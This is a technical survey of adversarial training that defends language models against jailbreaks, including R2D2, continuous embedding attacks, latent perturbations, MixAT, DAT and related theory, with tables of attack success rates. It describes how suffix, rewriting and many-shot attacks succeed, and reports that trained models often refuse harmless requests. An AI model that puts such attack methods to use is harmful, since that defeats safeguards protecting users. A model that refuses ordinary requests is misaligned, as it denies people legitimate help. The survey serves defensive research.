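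The away term has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the term by 13.8, although the change makes no practical difference. Raising the refusal's probability from one half to one lowers the toward term by only 0.69. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away term tended to dominate training and that the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cutoff for each safety term, below which further reductions in the term barely lower the training loss.

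### Searching for text during training

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as the first adversarial training method to protect language models against a variety of attacks. R2D2 trains models against GCG, the gradient-guided token search. One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 processor, so running a new attack for every training example was impractical.

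R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each update, it takes eight of them, improves them with five GCG steps against the model's current weights, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Training Mistral 7B for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running eight full attacks per update would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

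GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models may need training against several different attacks to become robust in general.

### Perturbing embeddings instead

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the text search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), limits the Euclidean distance each token's embedding can move. For the three 7-billion-parameter models, the limit was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding norm. Training used about seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

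Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one, whose probabilities are written p₀:

$$h=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\tilde y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The loss is lowest when the refusal has become e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to the harmful answer as it was in the original model without an attack. Going further raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of the square. This must be a slip, because it would reward moving away from the target.)

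The table gives results before and after training. The three attack columns show success rates on 40 harmful requests. The last column shows how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9% → 38.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 38.9% → 37.5% | 100% → 100% |
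| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4% → 67.3% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 69.4% → 67.2% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 60.3% → 56.7% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 43.2% → 43.0% | 97.5% → 95% |

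Training on perturbed embeddings thus gave substantial protection against attacks that use real text. The perturbations were necessary for this protection. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran similar training on Gemma and Phi-3 without them, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. PAIR, however, remained effective against Mistral and the CAT version of Phi-3.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks, which are faster, to predict the result of GCG. The p-value they give, 0.0075, implies that the correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma.

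They report needing 299 times fewer forward and backward passes through the network than R2D2, which is the ratio for CAPO. For CAT, the ratio is 708, based on their own counts of 165.6 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT. The R2D2 count assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, based on R2D2's published code, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' paper describes 500 updates with eight prompts each.

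### Perturbing internal activations

Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a new set of numbers, called activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb these activations. If f is the part of the network before the perturbation and g the part after it, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big),\qquad \delta=\arg\min_{\delta'\in S}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta'),\,\tilde y\big).$$

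The attack searches for activations that lead to the harmful answer, and training then adjusts the later layers so that the model refuses anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that this removes harmful capabilities more thoroughly, because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do. In their jailbreak experiments, they perturbed four layers as well as the embeddings.

The most successful of six attacks worked 48.8% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B, 14.3% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training. The MMLU scores were 63.8%, 63.9% and 61.3%, respectively. The measured success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers the automatic grader counted as successful jailbreaks were not. They also found prompts by hand that still got harmful answers from the trained model.

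On Llama 2, their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. Nearly all of GCG's passes are forward passes that can run in large batches, so counting passes exaggerates the difference in processor time.

### Combining text and embedding attacks

An embedding perturbation stays close to the original request, whereas a paraphrase can move far away from it. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine the two. If P(x) is a set of paraphrases of the request x, their allowed set is

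$$\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in P(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

About half of the training batches start from paraphrases and the rest from the original requests. All of them then receive embedding perturbations.

Dékány and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks got a harmful answer. For Zephyr, 70% of requests were broken after CAT and 77.5% after training on paraphrases alone. Training on paraphrases and perturbed embeddings in separate batches lowered the share to 22.5%, and perturbing the paraphrases themselves lowered it to 15% (12.5% in the paper's text). This last method cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding some GCG attacks to it halved the share to 7.5% but raised the cost to $80.

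They also tried generating all the adversarial examples in advance from the original model. The share of requests on which attacks succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. Generating fresh attacks against the current weights therefore matters here too, as it did when Hauser and colleagues compared fixed and fresh attacks on text classifiers.

### Two methods from 2026

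Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the attack unchanged but give more weight to the training examples on which it does best. Their method, WARDEN, considers every reweighting of the examples within a given distance of equal weights and minimizes the highest weighted loss. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Apart from a term that does not depend on the losses ℓ_i, the objective becomes

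$$T\,\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/T}\Big),$$

where a lower T puts more weight on hard examples. For two examples with losses of 0 and 2, the ordinary average is 1. The formula gives 1.05 at T = 10, 1.43 at T = 1 and 1.93 at T = 0.1. WARDEN either learns T along with the weights or calculates the best value at each update.

Adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr, the average fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing hard examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those used in training.

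Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, 2026) focus on which requests the model is trained on. They argue that small datasets leave out simple rewordings. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate varied prompts for each harmful answer, keeps the 16 most effective, and applies CAT to them.

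Under their theorem, if the size of the loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of v, the expected robust losses on the two kinds of prompt differ by at most 2Mv. With M = 10 and v = 0.1, the difference can be up to 2. Nobody knows v for real prompts, and M may be very large because the loss contains logarithms of probabilities. Keeping only the most effective prompts also changes their distribution, which the theorem does not account for. The theorem is therefore a reason to want a good generator, but it does not provide a usable limit on the robust loss.

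### Stronger tests

Results for the same attack vary greatly between research groups. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time on Zephyr trained with CAT, but Dékány and colleagues measured 42.5% on the released model. For R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues reported 60% in their table and 40% in their text, while Dékány and colleagues measured only 7.5%. Small samples add uncertainty. Even if an attack fails on all 40 requests, its true success rate on similar requests could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

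Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds gives a better lower limit on a model's vulnerability. The table compares two such tests of Llama 3 8B. The "answered" columns show the share of harmless requests that models answered in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Training | Broken, Dékány and colleagues | Answered, same test | Broken, Hu and colleagues | Answered, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
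| No adversarial training | 90% | 98.0% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 40% | 63.6% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 15% | 47.6% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | not tested | not tested | 36% | 46.4% |

The two groups used different requests, attacks and graders, so the columns are not directly comparable. Most of the increase in Hu and colleagues' test comes from one newer attack. Without it, no single attack succeeded more than 15% of the time against any of the four adversarially trained models, and MixAT did slightly better than DAT. The newer attack generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training procedure, and some of the same researchers developed both. DAT may therefore lead partly because it was trained against the attack that decided the comparison. An attack designed to defeat DAT might succeed on more than 36% of requests.

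DAT needs both of its parts. When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts without perturbing the embeddings, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests.

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Average success rates ranged from 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% on Mistral 7B, but every model had at least one attack that succeeded at least 64% of the time. Xu and colleagues also compared five defenses, which did not include the methods above. Circuit Breakers, the only one that fine-tuned the model, reduced attack success on Mistral by 23% to 97%, depending on the attack.

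### Refusing harmless requests

In both tests in the table, the adversarially trained versions of Llama 3 refused many harmless requests that the original model answered. Their MMLU scores barely changed, so knowledge tests alone would not reveal the problem.

One reason is that researchers usually run these tests without the chat template, the formatting that marks a prompt as a user's message. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template but answered only 42.5% of their harmless requests with it, and refused "Tell me a story". With the template, it also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly direct commands, and the models had partly learned to refuse that style. They still answered some harmful requests written in a different style.

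Dékány and colleagues' attempts to apply latent adversarial training to Zephyr show that resisting attacks can conflict with answering harmless requests. One version answered 93.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of harmful ones. Another version lowered the attack success rate to 52.5% but answered only 38.4% of the harmless requests. An attack success rate therefore means little without the same model's refusal rate on harmless requests, measured with the same formatting.

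### What the classical theorems assume

The classical robust loss covers a bounded set of alterations that represents everything the attacker can do. CAT's allowed set is bounded too, but it leaves out the attacker's real options. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 lengths apart, about 19 times the largest distance that CAT allowed for the 7-billion-parameter models. The set therefore contains few word substitutions, if any, and no added words at all. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, embedding attacks broke every model they had trained. DAT has no distance limit during training and relies on the number of attack steps to keep perturbations small. (Theorems about simplified transformers offer a partial explanation of why embedding perturbations help against text, and have led to a variant called ER-CAT.)

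There is also no single correct label. For a classifier, a loss below ln 2 rules out an error. In the language-model objective, the away term covers only one of many harmful answers, so the model could make that answer very unlikely and still give another harmful one. A low toward term is more informative. If it is 0.1 for a prompt, the model gives the chosen refusal with probability e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90, so all other answers together have probability at most 10%. But this bound holds only for that prompt, and the attack does not search for the prompt on which refusal is least likely.

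The inner maximization is also far from exact. R2D2 takes five GCG steps per update, whereas Dékány and colleagues used 500 to test their models. Even if the attack were exact, Danskin's theorem would not justify the training step, because the attack maximizes only the harmful answer's probability while training lowers the whole loss. The attack and the training step also optimize different objectives in Robey and colleagues' non-zero-sum method for images. Gao and colleagues' theorem allows any attack, but even if someone extended it to pretrained models, it would bound the loss only on the perturbed embeddings, not on the prompts an attacker can type.

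### Raising the cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that a defense without a proof is still useful if it makes attacks harder. Suppose an attacker keeps trying prompts, and a monitoring system catches 1% of attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, the system catches the attacker before the first success only about 2% of the time. If training reduces the success rate to 0.5%, this rises to about 67%. Mazeika and colleagues make a related argument for combining trained refusals with filters. A jailbroken model could help a user get around an output filter, for example by encoding its answer, so a filter works better if the model is hard to jailbreak.

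This argument depends on how little effort a successful attack can take, which average success rates don't measure. When Xu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B without any added defense, the attacks used from about 900 to 444,000 tokens each, and the one that used the fewest succeeded on 57.5% of requests. Training that stops only the attacks that need many tokens would barely hinder someone who knows one that needs few. Attackers can also share a prompt that works, so the effort of finding it protects a model only until the prompt becomes public, unless the developer can block it quickly.

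## Theorems about adversarially trained linear transformers

Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, but the resulting models also resist many jailbreaks written in ordinary text. Three recent papers study the theory of adversarial training in transformers using a much simpler model, a transformer with linear attention that learns small statistical tasks from its prompt. Two analyze training on an upper bound of the robust loss, but their guarantees are too loose to show that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. The third proves optimal robustness, but against attacks on a different part of the prompt.

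### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations can usually translate the next word.

Theorists often study prompts made of numbers instead of words. Each task has a hidden random vector w. The prompt contains N examples, each with an input x_i and a label y_i = w·x_i, followed by a query x_q. The model has to predict y_q = w·x_q. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Λ. Every training prompt has a new w, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

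Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax. With one linear layer and suitable starting weights, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot A x_q),$$

where A is a matrix of trained weights. This is the same as estimating w with one step of gradient descent from zero, rescaled by A. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, w = 3 and A = 1. The examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3) give an average product of 3, so the model predicts 6 for a query of 2.

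If an attacker moves the second input from −1 to −0.5 but leaves its label unchanged, the average product falls to 2.25 and the prediction to 4.5. These theories represent a jailbreak suffix as M altered examples at the end of the prompt. The attacker can move each example's input by a limited Euclidean distance but cannot change the labels.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that an attacker who can replace a single example can make an ordinarily trained one-layer linear transformer give any answer. If the prompt has 40 examples and the replacement example's input x satisfies x·Ax_q = 2, giving that example a label of 2,000 adds 100 to the prediction. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to identify and discard outliers. The same attack works after adversarial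 training unless A is zero, so any guarantee for this model requires a limit on the attacker.

### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

Searching for long adversarial suffixes during training is expensive. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether training on short ones is enough. In their version of the problem, the attacker appends M examples to the original N and may move each of their inputs by at most ε:

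$$\min_{A}\;\mathbb{E}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\tfrac12(\hat y-y_q)^2.$$

For the prediction formula above, the worst attack is easy to describe. It moves every altered input along Ax_q or against it, which shifts the prediction by ε‖Ax_q‖Σ|y_i|/(N+M), where the sum runs over the altered examples. The average loss over random prompts is harder to handle, so Fu and colleagues minimize an upper bound on it instead. They prove that training on this bound with infinitesimally small steps converges to

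$$A=(\Gamma\Lambda+\varepsilon^2\psi I)^{-1}\Lambda,\qquad \psi=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}.$$

Tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of an input's entries. The matrix Γ is close to Λ when the prompt has many examples. The term ε²ψ makes predictions smaller, and it grows with the suffix length and the size of the perturbations the attacker can make.

Let M_train be the suffix length in training and M_test the length in the attack. If both are at most of order N, and ε is proportional to √d for inputs with d entries, the robust loss on new tasks is at most

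$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{N^2M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The last term depends on suffix length only through √M_test / M_train. For a fixed N, doubling the length of the training suffix therefore keeps this term the same when the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long.

This result describes scaling and does not establish that any particular short suffix is enough. With N = 400 and M_test = 100, the last term falls to 1 only when M_train reaches 200, twice the length of the attack. If d is 10,000, a training suffix of length 20 brings the last term to 10,000, the same order as the first term. Longer training suffixes then improve the bound little. The constants hidden in the O-notation could change either length.

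The full bound also contains the term 2Tr(Λ). A model that ignores its prompt and always outputs zero has a loss of ½Tr(Λ) under any attack, so the bound is always more than four times that model's loss.

A numerical example suggests that a loose proof is not the only reason for this. With d = 20, N = 80, M = 20, entries with variance 1, and ε = √20 (about the length of a typical input), the formula gives A = 0.058 times the identity matrix. On unaltered prompts, the model's average answer is therefore about 6% of the correct value. Its loss under the worst attack is about 12, compared with about 90 for an ordinarily trained model and 10 for a model that always answers zero. Adversarial training removes most of the damage here by making the model almost ignore its examples.

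### Tests of the square-root relation

Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens and compared the success rates with √M_test / M_train. With GCG as the test attack, the correlation was above 0.7 for all five models.

For four other suffix attacks, the results were mixed. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.0 for GCQ and −0.12 for one version of AutoDAN. Fu and colleagues point out that training had reduced the success rates of some of these attacks to nearly zero, which leaves little variation to explain. Even the strong correlations are not evidence for the square root in particular, because success rates that rise with M_test and fall with M_train would also correlate with other ratios, such as M_test / M_train.

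The practical finding is better supported. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training with 50-token suffixes.

Longer training suffixes did not help against PAIR, an attack that rewrites the whole request and that the theory does not model. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes but was 55% after training with 50-token suffixes.

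### Adding an embedding matrix

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extended this analysis to embedding perturbations. (They are the researchers who analyzed robust overfitting in wide networks.) Their model first multiplies each input by a trainable embedding matrix W. During training, the attacker perturbs the embeddings of all N examples:

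$$\min_{W,A}\;\mathbb{E}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\tfrac12\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(Wx_i+\delta_i)\cdot A\,Wx_q-y_q\Big)^2.$$

At test time, the attacker instead alters the inputs x_i of the last M examples, each by at most ρ. Similarly, a language model can be trained on perturbed embeddings and then attacked with text.

Fu and Wang do not solve this min-max problem either. They split the prediction error into four parts and use the fact that the square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares. The resulting objective is four times the true loss even when ε = 0. For the model that minimizes it, the robust loss is at most

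$$O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M^2\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The singular values σ_i are the factors by which W stretches its inputs in different perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest. (The published theorem has M where this formula has M². The proof loses a factor of M when it adds up the effects of the altered examples.)

A larger training radius ε lowers the bound. With two singular values, 2 and 0.5, the fraction is 15.1 at ε = 1 and 1.0 at ε = 2. Evening out the singular values also lowers the bound. With both values at 1.25, the fraction is 1.4 at ε = 1. Fu and Wang conclude that the effect of ε "clearly explains" why embedding perturbations protect against attacks on the input.

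### Why a lower bound need not mean a more robust model

The O(1) term is Tr(Λ), twice the loss from always predicting zero. It remains because the proof drops a negative term that measures how well the model's predictions match the correct answers. Without that term, smaller predictions lower the bound whether or not they are more accurate.

This can reverse the conclusion. With single-number inputs of variance 1, a very large number of examples and W = 1, the trained model multiplies the correct answer by 1/(1 + ε²). Suppose the attacker may move every example's input by 1.

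| Training radius ε | Prediction without an attack, as share of correct answer | Upper bound | Actual loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.02 | 0.48 |

As ε grows, the bound falls while the loss under attack rises towards 0.5, the loss of a model that always answers zero. At ε = 1, the original min-max problem also has a different solution. The best model with this prediction formula leaves the correct answer unscaled and has a loss of 0.32. Shrinking the predictions did reduce the loss in the earlier example with 20 entries per input, so the effect of a larger radius depends on the setting.

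Fu and Wang's proof also treats one term of the objective as a constant, although it depends on the trainable embedding matrix W. Enlarging W makes a perturbation of fixed size matter less, a problem that Miyato and colleagues avoided by rescaling their word embeddings. In the single-number example with ε = 1, the lowest value of the objective is 1 for W = 1, 0.2 for W = 3 and 0.02 for W = 10. The objective therefore has no minimum, and the theorem does not determine which embeddings training will produce. With the corrected factor, the bound does hold for any fixed W if the other weights are optimal for that W.

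### ER-CAT on six language models

The bound led Fu and Wang to propose Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training, or ER-CAT. It adds a penalty to the CAT loss for uneven singular values in the language model's embedding matrix:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where σ̄ is their mean. During training, the penalty lowered the largest singular value, raised the smallest and changed the mean by less than 2%.

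Fu and Wang tested six models against GCG, BEAST, GCQ, AutoDAN, DeepInception and PAIR. The table shows the average success rate of the six attacks. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success, original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate, original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
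| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT and ER-CAT both greatly reduced attack success. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT left Vicuna and Mistral more useful but somewhat less robust, and Llama 2 and Qwen more robust but slightly less useful. On Llama 3.1 and Gemma, it did slightly worse than CAT against attacks and had a lower win rate. Fu and Wang's claim of a better trade-off therefore fits four of the six models.

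These differences may not come from the penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the safety loss a lower weight than CAT did (0.1 instead of 0.5), which could by itself preserve more useful answers. Fu and Wang do not report a run with the lower weight but without the penalty. When they varied β from 0.2 to 1.0, neither usefulness nor robustness changed in a consistent direction. They suggest that the optimizer's rescaling of gradients hides the effect of β.

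The results also depend on how one counts successes. The attack figures above are averages over five attempts with each prompt. If one success in five attempts counts as a break, PAIR broke the ER-CAT version of Vicuna on 30% of requests and the CAT version on 14%.

### Optimal robustness for a family of classification tasks

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano proved a much stronger result for a different attack. The attacker can move the query by a distance of at most R but can't change the examples in the prompt.

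Each task has two classes, labeled +1 and −1, whose inputs are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. A random rotation turns both distributions, so the model has to estimate their orientation from the examples. The robust Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could have under attack, even one built with the task's exact distribution.

Before the rotation, the best classifier weights the features by

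$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with R. Suppose that the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 20, because the second feature is small but steady. This classifier makes 1.3% errors on unaltered queries and about 99% when R = 0.5. The best weights against that attack are in the ratio 1 to 0.43. They give 29% errors under attack and 14% without one.

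Kumano trains a linear transformer on T tasks with N examples each. Because the model's output is linear in the query, the worst alteration has a simple formula, and no upper bound has to replace the robust loss. With high probability, the robust error on a new task exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most a constant times

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1N.$$

The excess approaches zero only if both the number of tasks and the number of examples grow. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the first term, and doubling the number of examples halves the second.

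The theorem requires R to be less than the length of μ, since otherwise the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes. It also requires at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the two classes differ (2 in the two-feature example). It assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest robust loss on the training tasks.

Under the same conditions, Kumano proves that standard training leaves a fixed gap to the robust Bayes error whenever R is positive and r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Standard training converges to the weights that are best without an attack. If r = 1, both kinds of training lead to the same direction, and standard training is also optimal.

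Kumano's proof that training reaches the optimum covers only a special case with two layers and r of at most 2, in which only the last layer's attention matrix is trainable. The output is then a linear function of the trainable weights plus a constant, so the robust loss is convex, as it was for logistic regression. The proof also assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region during training.

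Although optimally robust, the adversarially trained model makes more errors on unaltered queries when r is at least 2, as in the two-feature example. Under further conditions on the size of μ, R and the variances, the prompt needs only one example to bring ordinary accuracy within a fixed distance of the best possible, but on the order of √d examples to do the same for robust accuracy.

Synthetic experiments with d = 100 and r = 10 matched the theory closely. With 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 examples per task, a ten-layer model almost reached the robust Bayes error. A two-layer model also came close, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary.

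Kumano's work follows a 2025 paper, written with Kera and Yamasaki, on transfer to new tasks in one-layer linear transformers. According to Kumano, that paper bounds only the average margin by which the model is right under attack, and allows features of only two sizes. The average margin can be positive even when most answers are wrong. For example, a margin of 9 on 20% of the queries and −1 on the other 80% gives an average of 1.

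### Softmax attention and depth

The theorems do not cover ordinary transformers, but some experiments do. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on the regression tasks, using 20-entry inputs and 40 examples per prompt. An attacker could also make these models produce chosen outputs, but adversarial training made this much harder. Training against K altered examples helped even when the attacker altered more than K, which agrees qualitatively with the result by Fu and colleagues.

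However, attacks designed for the linear transformer transferred poorly to the GPT-2 models. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger models that differed only in their random starting weights. These models may solve the same task by different methods, so a formula for the linear transformer's worst case may not describe theirs.

Kumano tested six-layer softmax transformers on pairs of image classes that did not appear in training. The models received each image as a summary of a few hundred numbers. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. These results show that robustness can carry over to new tasks in a small softmax model. They don't guarantee robustness against stronger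 attacks, and nobody has shown that the models approach the best possible robust error.

### From vectors to tokens

To connect their theory to text, Fu and colleagues represent each token by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing one token with another then moves the input a distance of √2. A ball of that radius contains every possible replacement, but it also contains points that match no token, so in this respect the theoretical attacker has more freedom than a real one.

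The attacker has less power in another respect, because it cannot change the labels of the examples it alters. In a language model, by contrast, a token is both part of the input and the label for the text before it, so changing the token changes both.

### Pretraining, and refusal in place of regression

The linear transformers start from specially chosen weights and train on random tasks from one known distribution. Developers instead start from a model already trained on a vast amount of text. In the ER-CAT experiments, adversarial training then consisted of 60 updates, each with eight harmful requests and 56 ordinary ones. The theorems do not describe how such a short phase changes existing weights.

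The objectives differ too. In the regression theory, any large error counts as a success for the attacker, whereas a jailbreak must produce a harmful answer. A language model should also refuse some requests and answer others, but the regression model has only one kind of prompt and one loss. The theory therefore cannot predict whether training will make a model refuse harmless requests, which was the main drawback of continuous adversarial training in practice.

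Most jailbreaks also don't teach the model a task through examples. Many-shot jailbreaking comes closest, since it fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. Fu and colleagues cite it as a reason to study long prompts. The attacker writes both the requests and the answers, which Anwar and colleagues allow but the two upper-bound theorems do not.
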